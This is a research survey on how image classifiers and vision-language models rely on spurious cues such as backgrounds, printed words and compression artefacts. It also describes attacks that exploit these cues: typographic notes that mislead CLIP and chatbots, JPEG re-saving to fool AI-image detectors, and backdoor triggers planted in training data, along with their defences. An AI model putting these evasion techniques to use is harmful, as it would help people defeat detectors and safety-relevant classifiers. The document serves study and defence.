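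To test what an adversary could achieve by choosing the background, Xiao and colleagues placed each object on backgrounds from other classes and recorded whether a model trained on IN-9L predicted the background's class. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background had this effect. With random backgrounds, a ResNet-50 trained on the same data still classified 75.6% of images correctly, so an adversary who can choose the background causes far more errors than random backgrounds do.

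Some backgrounds fooled the model much more often than others. The most effective insect background led it to label 52% of non-insect objects "insect", while many others rarely fooled it. For 66.55% of non-insect objects, at least one insect background fooled the model. Both figures depend on how many backgrounds are tried, because trying more can raise them but not lower them.

Of the fixes tested, training on Mixed-Rand, where the background is unrelated to the label, worked best. The resulting model scored 17.3 points higher on Mixed-Rand than a model trained on the original images, and 22.3 points higher on Mixed-Next, where the background always matches a wrong class. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five versions that contain the object, and fell to about 15%, just above chance, on backgrounds alone. It was less accurate than the other model on the original photographs,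 where the background usually helps. Adversarial training on small perturbations did not narrow the gap.

### CounterAnimal and unedited photographs

ImageNet-9 consists of unrealistic composite images, and its test of background reliance was designed for ImageNet models. By 2024, many systems instead used CLIP, a kind of model OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions from hundreds of millions or billions of web images. It can then classify a picture without further training by choosing the closest match among captions such as "A photo of a flamingo". On variants of ImageNet, CLIP models had seemed far more robust than models trained on ImageNet itself. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) argues that those variants mainly test for ImageNet's biases, and introduces a dataset called CounterAnimal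 to test for CLIP's.

The researchers chose a set of ImageNet animals and collected the latest 300–800 photographs of each from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. They removed unclear pictures by hand and labelled each background as one of 14 types, such as snow, grass, water or sky. They then ran one CLIP model on the photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. They kept only the animals for which the model's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each of these animals, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

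The model used for selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. Average accuracy across the 45 animals fell from 67.1% to 37.0%.

Part of that drop arises because the best and worst backgrounds were chosen using one model's results, so chance errors in those results exaggerate the difference for that model. Models with the same architecture but different training data had smaller drops, of 22–24 points. The selecting model's own drop also fell, to 23.5 points, when Wang and colleagues replaced its single caption with an average over 80 wordings. Most of the effect therefore carried over to other models and captions.

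### Data size, data curation and model size

Wang and colleagues tested CLIP models of several sizes and training sets. LAION400M and LAION2B contain about 400 million and two billion image-caption pairs from the web. DataComp1B and DFN2B contain about one billion and two billion pairs that their makers filtered much more strictly. In the table, ViT-B/16 is the smallest model and ViT-bigG/14 is the largest. The last column shows the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones, calculated from the accuracies.

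| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 | 1.78 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 1.75 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp1B | 80.4 | 64.2 | 16.1 | 1.82 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN2B | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 | 1.96 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 1.90 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 1.88 |
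| ViT-L/14 | DFN2B | 90.8 | 80.6 | 10.2 | 2.11 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION2B | 85.7 | 73.1 | 12.6 | 1.88 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 1.85 |

Five times as much data of the same kind reduced ViT-B/16's drop by less than one point. Even this may overstate the benefit, since the model that selected the photographs was trained on LAION400M, which puts other models trained on that data at a disadvantage. Stricter filtering helped much more. With about two billion pairs in each dataset, the drop was 20.0 points for LAION2B and 14.4 for the more strictly filtered DFN2B. Among models trained on LAION2B, the drop shrank with model size, from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14, although the trend was not perfectly smooth.

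A smaller drop may only mean that a model makes fewer mistakes of every kind, not that it relies less on the background. Wang and colleagues allowed for this by comparing models on effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on hard photographs exceeds the level predicted from its accuracy on easy ones. They again found that filtering and model size helped more than extra data. The error ratios are less encouraging, because a hard background nearly doubled the error rate for almost every model in the table. Better models made fewer mistakes on both easy and hard photographs, but the ratio was no lower for the largest models or those trained on the best-filtered data.

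### Whether ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP

Models trained on ImageNet had smaller drops on CounterAnimal than many CLIP models. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet lost 10.0 points, while CLIP models with the same architecture lost 14.4–20.9. Wang and colleagues concluded that ImageNet models are more robust to the spurious features in CounterAnimal. This holds for the dataset, but its photographs were chosen because a CLIP model failed on them, which biases the comparison against CLIP models.

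In an appendix, they repeated the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 choosing the backgrounds. It often chose differently. For box turtles, for example, CLIP's worst background was earth and ResNet-50's was water. The drops, in points, were:

| Model | Photographs chosen by CLIP | Photographs chosen by ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
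| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 7.7 | 12.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION400M | 20.9 | 20.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION2B | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, DFN2B | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 15.1 | 14.1 |

Every ImageNet model did worse on the new selection, and the ImageNet ViT-B/16 lost its advantage. Its drop of 18.4 points was within the 14.6–20.5 range for CLIP models of the same architecture. The drops for most CLIP models changed little, which suggests that some backgrounds are hard for both kinds of model. The experiment is not evidence that either kind is more robust in general. It also shows that a test built from one model's failures will tend to favour models trained on different data.

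### Where CLIP's associations come from

The hard backgrounds may be hard because they are rare in the training data. Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a related collection of about five billion pairs, for the 100 images that best matched each animal's name, and counted the backgrounds after discarding cartoons and irrelevant pictures. They found 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass, and 78 African hunting dogs on grass and three in front of trees. The easy background was more common for most animals, but Arctic foxes, which CLIP recognised better on snow, appeared on grass 26 times and on snow 23 times. With so few images per animal, the counts support the explanation only loosely.

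Training a model to match pictures with captions does not necessarily protect it from shortcuts, even though captions contain more information than labels. Wang and colleagues proved this for a simplified linear version of CLIP, assuming that the background correlates strongly with the object named in the caption, contributes a strong signal and is less noisy than the object's own features. Under these assumptions, the model learns to match captions to backgrounds and often gets pictures wrong when the object appears against an unusual background.

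Another test used ColoredCOCO, a dataset with nine classes of object on coloured backgrounds. Each class had its own background colour in 80% of the training images, and the colours changed in testing. Fine-tuning CLIP with its caption-matching loss made it no more robust than standard fine-tuning on labels. Captions that named the background colour did not help either.

### How much of the CounterAnimal gap is due to backgrounds

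The hard photographs in CounterAnimal may differ from the easy ones in more than background. For instance, flamingos in the sky are flying, while flamingos in water are usually standing. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by removing the backgrounds. If backgrounds caused the whole accuracy gap between the easy and hard photographs, removing them should close it.

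One method uses a segmentation model to divide a picture into separate objects. For each object, it paints everything else grey, crops the picture to the object and enlarges the crop to the original size. A CLIP model classifies each crop, and the method keeps the prediction for the crop most likely to show the main object. The main version chooses the crop for which CLIP's probability for the correct label is highest. It therefore needs the correct label in advance, so it is useful for diagnosis but not as a working classifier.

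Cropping the photographs reduced CLIP ViT-L/14's gap between easy and hard ones from 15.0 points to 8.5 when the correct label was used to choose the crop, and to 8.8 when it wasn't. Rubinstein and colleagues concluded that backgrounds are a factor, but that the hard photographs are also harder for other reasons, by roughly 8–10 points.

The reduction was much smaller, from 17.0 to 15.2 points, with AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the object's outline as an extra input alongside the whole picture. This result is weaker evidence about the photographs, because AlphaCLIP can still use the background. On Waterbirds, giving AlphaCLIP the bird's location produced a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, whereas greying out the background and cropping produced 96.0%.

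The 6.5-point reduction for ordinary CLIP doesn't isolate the effect of the background, because cropping also enlarges the animal. If animals are smaller in the hard photographs, enlarging them would narrow the gap even if CLIP ignored the background. Choosing the crop that best supports the correct label could also help the hard photographs more than the easy ones.

The same treatment removed most of the worst-group errors on two datasets made by pasting objects onto backgrounds. CLIP ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy rose from 83.6% to 96.0% on Waterbirds and from 87.2% to 100% on UrbanCars, a similar dataset of cars in city and country scenes. On Mixed-Rand, the treatment removed about two-fifths of the errors, raising accuracy from 91.9% to 95.2%. Even the 91.9% without treatment is well above the 78.0% of the best models that Xiao and colleagues listed in 2020, but the background gap can't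 be calculated without a matching score on Mixed-Same.

### Which part of the picture CLIP uses

Another approach is to leave the photograph unchanged and find out which region drives the answer. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, did this for CLIP. CLIP divides a picture into small square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Their method groups similar patches into regions, such as the animal, the water and the bank. It then prevents the model from drawing on one region at a time and measures how far the match between picture and caption falls. If $s$ is the original similarity and $s_k$ the similarity without region $k$, that region's importance is

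$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}.$$

Agarwal and colleagues combined these scores with outlines of the animals to sort CLIP's mistakes by whether the object or the background mainly drove them. CLIP ViT-B/16 mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs in CounterAnimal and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up only 6.23% of the mistakes in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group, or about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones. They therefore account for only 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the two error rates. Confusion between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs, was far more common, at 60.4% of errors.

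This probably understates the role of backgrounds. An error counts as object-driven if the model drew mainly on the animal, even if the background decided the choice between two similar species. The calculation also leaves out correct answers, some of which rely on the background. CLIP, for example, recognised one water ouzel, a river bird, mainly from the water around it. Background cues like this raise accuracy on the easy photographs, which widens the gap without causing any errors. Even so, the region test and the masking experiment both indicate that something other than the background accounts for more than half of the gap.

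Agarwal and colleagues then built COVAR, a test that deliberately varies the background. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, such as beaches, railway tracks and kitchens, which gave 33,000 images. CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy was 23.8 points lower on average than on the original photographs, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Part of the drop may come from flaws in the editing, because this comparison, unlike the background gap, has no baseline of edited images with suitable backgrounds.

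### Small objects and objects away from the centre

Photographers usually centre their subject and make it large. In ImageNet, the object's bounding box covers about half of the picture on average. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested how models' reliance on backgrounds changes when the object is smaller or off-centre. To build their dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, they cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and filled in the holes with an image-generation model. They then pasted the objects at three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, onto either their original background or one from a random image.

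A ResNet-50 that scored 80.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs had these accuracies:

| Share of picture covered by the object's box | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| 9/64 | 62.2% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
| 1/4 | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |

For a centred object, a random background lowered accuracy by 16.6 points when the object covered a quarter of the picture and by 38.8 points when it covered about a seventh. ConvNeXt-Base, a stronger model, lost 12.4 points at the largest object size, 23.6 at the middle size and 39.5 at the smallest. The object's size mattered more than its position. Fatima and colleagues also took objects, mostly dogs, from classes that ConvNeXt-Base could seldom identify from the background alone, and put them on backgrounds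 from classes that it often could, such as volleyball. On these images, ResNet-50 identified none of the smallest objects placed in corners.

These losses are not directly comparable with the background gap, because the objects were pasted as rectangles that included some of their old surroundings, and the edges stand out more on a random background than on their own. When Fatima and colleagues cut the objects out along their outlines instead, ResNet-50 lost 26.1 points at the middle size rather than 38.8. But its accuracy was also lower throughout, because the automatic outlines were often poor, especially for small or thin objects such as insects. Less heavily edited images provide some evidence for the same pattern. When the objects were removed from ImageNet photographs and the holes filled in, ConvNeXt-Base could still label more of the pictures in classes whose objects are usually small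 or off-centre, although the correlation was weak.

A model can do well on ordinary photographs and still rely on the background when an object is far away. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images from every combination of object size, position and background, including those missing from its earlier training, greatly reduced this reliance. Its score on centred objects of the middle size with random backgrounds rose from 23.4% to 69.8%. The fine-tuned model scored 73.4% when those objects kept their own backgrounds.

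### Models that combine images and language

Many newer systems answer questions about pictures by connecting an image encoder to a language model. Wang and colleagues tested two from 2023, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA 1.5, both of which use CLIP-style encoders. To save computing time, they allowed only 20 possible labels for each animal. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% on easy photographs to 39.7% on hard ones, and LLaVA 1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%. With the same 20 labels, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 86.4% to 72.1%.

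The two systems with the smaller drops, of 8.3 and 10.0 points, were already wrong about most of the easy photographs, so their results do not show that adding a language model reduces background reliance. The results also depended heavily on how Wang and colleagues asked the question. They asked for the main object in the picture and compared the probability the model assigned to each possible answer. When they asked whether a particular animal was present instead, the models often identified animals that were not there.

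Models of this kind have improved a great deal since 2023, but in Roder and Schweighofer's 2026 Waterbirds test, Qwen3-VL-Thinking still did much worse on its worst group than overall.

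## How attackers exploit spurious features

A shortcut that rarely causes errors in ordinary use can still be a serious weakness once somebody wants the model to fail. The share of pictures that a misleading cue causes a model to get wrong is

$$P(\text{cue}) \times P(\text{error} \mid \text{cue}).$$

Suppose a spurious cue appears in one picture in a thousand and fools the model 80% of the time. In ordinary use it causes errors on 0.08% of pictures, too few to show up in a test score. An attacker who can add the cue to a picture succeeds 80% of the time. An attacker who can also choose among many cues may do better. For 87.5% of objects, for example, Xiao and colleagues found a background that fooled their model.

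An attacker needs to know which cue goes with which label and be able to add the cue to the input or remove it. Neither requires access to the model. The association comes from the training data, so anyone with a copy of the data can look for it or train a substitute model for a transfer attack. ImageNet, which many developers build on, is public. When a developer trains on private data, the attacker has to guess the association, but can often guess well from how other people photograph the same subjects.

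### Supplying a cue for the wrong class

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all of ImageNet for spurious features. They call a spurious feature harmful if it alone can make a model predict a class when no object of that class is in the picture. A bird feeder, for example, is harmful if a model labels an empty feeder "hummingbird".

The researchers began with the 2,048 learned features that a ResNet-50 passes to its last layer. For each class, they found the combinations of these features that varied most among its training images. They then synthesised a picture for each combination by altering a plain grey image to contain as much of that combination as possible. For each class, a person looked at the ten pictures that the model assigned to the class most confidently, each alongside the training images in which the same combination was strongest.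 If the images mainly showed something other than the class object, the person marked the combination as a spurious feature. The first round of labelling took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person had checked the results, 322 harmful features remained, in 233 classes. An attacker would need no more resources than the researchers did to run the same search.

Feeders were visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images, and parts of feeders in another 15%. Several ImageNet models labelled photographs of feeders "hummingbird" when no hummingbird was present, even when there were bees on the feeder and "bee" was a possible answer. Graffiti triggered the label "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves triggered "koala". A held-out test set can easily miss these errors because it may contain no images of feeders without hummingbirds. Other cues are shared by two classes,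 such as water jets, which appear with both fireboats and fountains. They appear more often with fireboats, so models labelled many fountains "fireboat".

Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 cues, none of which showed the class object. They scored each model by how often it gave a real photograph of the class a higher probability for that class than it gave a photograph of the cue alone. A perfect model scores 1. A ViT-B trained only on ImageNet scored 0.850, so it rated the cue photograph higher in about 15% of comparisons. The same architecture scored 0.917 after first being trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection in which some of the cues, including bird feeders, have their own classes. The photographs exaggerate the problem because the researchers kept only those that at least two of four chosen models got wrong. But the ViT-B was not one of those four,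 so its errors are evidence that an attacker can use knowledge of a public dataset against models they have never seen.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) used a looser criterion and found more spurious features. Paid workers judged whether each of the five features most predictive of a class belonged to the object itself. Of the 5,000 class-feature pairs, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes, and in 15 classes all five features were spurious. Some of these features may be useless to an attacker, because the workers did not have to establish that the feature on its own could trigger the class.

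Adding a spurious cue can also make a classifier miss what it was trained to detect. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, using features from a medical version of CLIP. The classifier had learned to treat a red tint as evidence against melanoma. When the researchers added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. After they retrained the classifier with random variation along the feature direction that represented redness, the same tint reduced accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6.

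An attacker can use an image generator to replace everything in a picture except the object. Agarwal and colleagues found that generated backgrounds lowered CLIP's accuracy, even though they had not searched for the worst background for each object. An attacker who generated many backgrounds and kept the most misleading one would probably lower accuracy further.

### Written words

Text in a web image, such as a shop sign or product label, often matches the image's caption. This makes text a useful cue in CLIP's training, but attackers can easily add misleading text to an image, which researchers call a typographic attack.

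Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed 660 kinds of object beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The dataset has 1,162 photographs and 206 different words or phrases. In a second version, they covered the writing with the note's own colour, so that the two versions differ only in the word. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word. Across 99 models that match pictures with text, the word lowered accuracy by 26 points on average. The table shows some of these models, along with systems that add a language model:

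| Model | Blank note (%) | Note with a word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 99.1 | 40.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION2B | 98.7 | 69.2 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99.5 | 96.8 |

OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it chose the written word more often than the object. Both LLaVA systems use the same image encoder, a close relative of that model, so the larger system's advantage must come from a later stage. Westerhoff and colleagues attribute it to the larger language model. The test is harder than an open question in one respect, because it allows only two answers and every mistake gives the attacker's word.

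Training data strongly affects scores on the photographs with words, and filtering that helps on the background tests doesn't always help on these. A ViT-B/16 trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered pool of image-caption pairs from the web, scored 88.7%. The same architecture scored 71.2% when trained only on the CommonPool pairs that an existing CLIP model rated as good matches. One possible reason is that CLIP rates a pair highly when the picture contains the words of its caption, so the filter keeps examples that teach a model to read the text in a picture instead of recognising the objects. Stricter filtering was associated with smaller losses on CounterAnimal's hard backgrounds, but a ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp's largest filtered set scored 68.4% on the photographs with words, no better than those trained on LAION's collections.

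Dreyer and colleagues also identified over 220 failures in CLIP, some due to printed words and others to spurious objects or ambiguous class names. CLIP was more easily fooled by printed words than classifiers trained on its image features with ImageNet labels, but less easily fooled by spurious objects. Longer text prompts, such as "an image of" followed by the class name, made CLIP more resistant to printed words.

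An attacker needs little inside knowledge to choose a word. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) took its 579 attack texts from ImageNet's public list of class names and added them to ImageNet photographs. The words don't have to be handwritten either. When Westerhoff and colleagues digitally put the same words back in a standard font, the outcome was the same as with the handwritten note for about 85% of photographs, averaged over the image-text models that did well when the notes were blank. Against those models, the digital words worked somewhat more often than the handwritten ones.

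### Removing a cue that a detector needs

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found in *Fake or JPEG?* that many datasets used to train detectors of AI-generated images contain real photographs saved as JPEGs and generated images saved as PNGs. JPEG compression discards some detail and leaves faint traces, while PNG keeps every pixel. This accidental difference lets a detector score well by treating the absence of compression traces as a sign of a fake. Someone who wants to pass off a generated image as a photograph can remove that sign by saving it as a JPEG.

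They tested this on GenImage, which combines ImageNet photographs with images from eight generators. They trained a separate ResNet-50 on each generator's images and tested each model on all eight generators. When they lightly compressed the generated test images, at quality 95 out of 100, average accuracy was 53.9%, barely above guessing. Almost all the errors were generated images classified as real.

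Compression might instead have destroyed genuine traces of the generator. To separate the two explanations, they used real photographs of faces that had never been compressed, which contain no such traces. A detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney classified 80.5% of them as real, rising to 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. These photographs had no generator traces to destroy, so the detector had learned to treat compression itself as evidence that a picture is real.

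Image size was a second artefact. Each generator produces square pictures of a fixed size, while ImageNet photographs vary. Detectors tended to do worse on real photographs close in size to the fakes in their training set. For example, the detector trained on BigGAN's pictures, which are 128 pixels wide, recognised most real photographs but often failed on very small ones.

Grommelt and colleagues then retrained detectors on real and generated images with the same compression. Accuracy on lightly compressed fakes and real photographs rose from 53.9% to 67.2%. For three generators, they also matched the images in size and in number per class, which cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Average accuracy across all eight generators still rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, and a second architecture, Swin-T, improved by about as much. Some earlier scores had been too high because detectors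 could use image size as a clue. Without that clue, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about seven points on images from Wukong, which has the same output size.

The detectors were still insecure after the artefact was removed. At a quality setting of 60, those retrained on equally compressed images averaged only 55.1%, compared with 50.6% for the originals. Heavy compression probably destroys the generator's traces, which rearranging the training data cannot restore. Other differences between real and generated images may also remain. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION images, while the real images in GenImage come from ImageNet, so a detector could still learn to distinguish the two collections by style.

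Later work tries to match the real and fake classes more closely. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) generates each fake from a real image, so that the two share content and format, and adds versions in which only the background has changed. It also tests detectors on datasets without the compression artefact, including one of images that have never been compressed. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) instead judges each image by how well it fits a model of real images. It reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed real photographs, so readers can see any dependence on compression.

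### Artefacts in other security datasets

The same fault occurs outside image detection. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over the previous decade. It found spurious correlations in 20% of the papers and at least some sampling bias (data that does not represent the real problem) in 90%. The papers were not a random sample. The 20% may also be too low, because when a paper had not examined why its model made its decisions, the reviewers often could not tell whether the model relied on spurious correlations.

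In AndroZoo, a large public collection of Android apps, harmless apps come mostly from Google's store and malicious ones often from Chinese app stores. A malware detector can therefore learn where an app came from instead of what it does. In one case study, Arp and colleagues trained DREBIN, an established detector, on such a mixture, and the address of Google's store became one of its five strongest signs that an app was harmless. DREBIN caught 96.4% of the malware in that dataset, but only 84.6% when both harmless and malicious apps came from Google's store, although overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. An attacker whose malware carries the marks of Google's store thus has a better chance of evading such a detector.

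Programs that identify who wrote a piece of code can also rely on spurious features. Researchers had tested them on entries to a programming contest, where participants often paste their own template into every entry, including parts they never use. When Arp and colleagues deleted the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. When they retrained the methods on cleaned files, accuracy fell by only 6% and 7%. The methods could learn real features of a programmer's style, but had relied on the template when it was present. Similarly, the Waterbirds networks had learned to recognise the bird but based their predictions on the background.

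### Planting the correlation in the training data

Attackers who can contribute to the training data can create a spurious feature instead of looking for one. In a backdoor attack, they add a trigger pattern to a small share of the training examples and make sure those examples have the label they want. Later they add the trigger to an input to make the model predict that label. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small red square added to 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, all relabelled as one class. Standard training treats the square like any other useful feature, because it predicts the label on every image that contains it. The model behaves normally on images without the trigger, so testing it on held-out images of that kind does not reveal the attack. In one of the paper's experiments, with 1.5% of the data altered, accuracy was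 86.6% on ordinary test images and 19.9% on the same images with the trigger.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that defences cannot in general detect altered examples by looking for outliers, as most do, because a trigger need not look unusual. They pasted hats onto ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. But the same data could have come from photographers who dressed up their cats. A program that inspects only the images and labels must classify both cases the same way, so it can identify the attack only by assuming something about what honest data or an attack looks like. The same holds for backgrounds. It is impossible to tell from the Waterbirds images alone whether someone put the waterbirds on water deliberately, as Sagawa and colleagues did, or photographed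 them there.

A second example involves no tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model answer "tennis ball" whatever else the picture shows. But the altered picture does contain a tennis ball, so deer antlers in CIFAR-10 are a more convincing example. Khaddaj and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding antlers to another animal makes a model more likely to answer "deer".

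The argument leaves room for evidence from outside the dataset, such as records of who supplied each image. Without such evidence, a defence rests on its assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how each common one can fail:

| What the defence assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Altered examples stand apart in the network's learned features | The attacker knows the defence and makes them blend in |
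| The trigger is small or has a certain form | The trigger is large but plausible, like a hat |
| Altered examples do not help the model on clean ones | The attacker leaves the labels correct |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features occur in only a few examples |

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ other examples with that feature are in the training set. Output here means how strongly the model favours the example's given label. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

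$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

A trigger has no effect on the model when no training example contains it, but a successful one changes the model's predictions once enough examples do. It must therefore be a strong feature at some point as the number of those examples grows. If a natural feature is even stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defender has reason to worry about it too.

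To measure strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 models for each experiment, each on a random part of CIFAR-10, and estimated how much every training image influenced the output on every other. Training on an image with the trigger strongly reinforces the model's output on other images that share it. The method searches for groups of images linked in this way, removes the images that appear in them most often, usually 10% of the dataset, and retrains the model. In eight experiments, this raised accuracy on images with the trigger from between 10.7% and 75.6% to between 83.1% and 85.1%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

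An older defence, which assumes that altered examples do not help on clean ones, did slightly better in six of the eight experiments. It did worse in the other two, both of which used correct labels for the altered images, and reached only 71.3% in one of them. This is what we would expect from the argument about assumptions.

The strongest-feature assumption also has weaknesses. In one experiment, 5% of the images contained the trigger, so a training sample of half the dataset already included so many that adding one more made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, and the method worked only after the researchers trained on smaller samples. They discovered the problem by comparing their estimates with the true list of altered images, which a defender would not have. Rare but legitimate features can also be strong. Khaddaj and colleagues say that a single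 extra picture of a rare dog breed can quickly improve accuracy on that breed, so a defence that removes images with the strongest feature could remove the pictures of that breed.

### Laboratory demonstrations and recorded attacks

In all these studies, researchers attacked models that they controlled or could query through a public interface. None of the studies documents a criminal or other outsider exploiting a spurious feature in a deployed system. Westerhoff and colleagues came closest to testing deployed systems when they queried GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 through their makers' interfaces, and those two models were among the hardest to mislead. The team's attack words included driving terms such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn", but they tested the attacks on still photographs, not on vehicles.

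Some work has moved from photographs to physical settings. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) used printed stickers against a household robot that picks up objects. It also describes SceneTAP, an attack that uses a language model to plan wording and placement that look natural in the scene. SceneTAP misled leading vision-language models in physical environments. Both are research demonstrations, but they make it less likely that the weakness exists only in edited images.

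*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* includes a test on real and generated images collected from Reddit, Facebook and X, which is the closest thing to field evidence for image detectors. Social media platforms often compress and resize uploads automatically, so a detector that depends on uncompressed files can fail without an attacker. A missed fake is therefore not enough to show that someone tried to evade detection.

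*Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* makes no claim about real-world harm from its laboratory success rates, because the rate at which an attack becomes dangerous depends on the domain. An attack that works one time in twenty may hardly matter in a photo library, but it could be enough for someone who can keep submitting pictures to a filter until one gets through.

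## Whether more data or more varied data helps image models

Changes to a biased dataset's size, diversity and curation have different effects on the shortcuts a model learns from it. Size is how many examples the dataset has, diversity is how many scenes, sources and object-scene pairings it covers, and curation is how its makers choose which examples to keep.

Suppose a developer has 100 photographs of cows, mostly on grass, and 100 of seals, mostly on beaches. The developer could collect ten times as many from the same source, or add 40 photographs of the rare pairings:

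| Dataset | Cow, grass | Cow, beach | Seal, grass | Seal, beach | Accuracy from the scene alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 5 | 5 | 95 | 95.0% |
| Ten times as many from the same source | 950 | 50 | 50 | 950 | 95.0% |
| Original plus 40 rare pairings | 95 | 25 | 25 | 95 | 79.2% |

Adding the 1,800 extra photographs doesn't change how well the background predicts the label, while adding the 40 chosen ones makes it a considerably weaker predictor. In the simplified model of statistical skew described earlier, the background's weight would level off at about 1.5 for the first two datasets and 0.67 for the third.

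The larger dataset still helps, because it contains 50 cows on beaches instead of five, and more examples of every kind help a model learn what a cow looks like. A model trained on it may make fewer mistakes in every scene but still depend on the scene. Adding new scenes doesn't necessarily reduce that dependence, since adding 1,000 cows in snow but no seals would make snow another cue for "cow". Curation can help by removing mislabelled pictures, or hurt by removing the cows on beaches because they look unusual.

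### Where CLIP's robustness came from

Most ImageNet models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new test set built by repeating ImageNet's collection process, while CLIP lost about 6. CLIP differed from those models in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its smaller drop: the size of the training set, its distribution, the captions used in training, the caption-like prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for matching each picture to its own caption and not to others.

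They compared models on effective robustness, the measure described earlier for CounterAnimal. Here it is a model's accuracy on the new test minus the accuracy that a curve $\beta$, fitted to ImageNet models, predicts from its score on the ordinary one:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

Earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy on both the original and shifted test distributions but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore ruled out dataset size as the cause.

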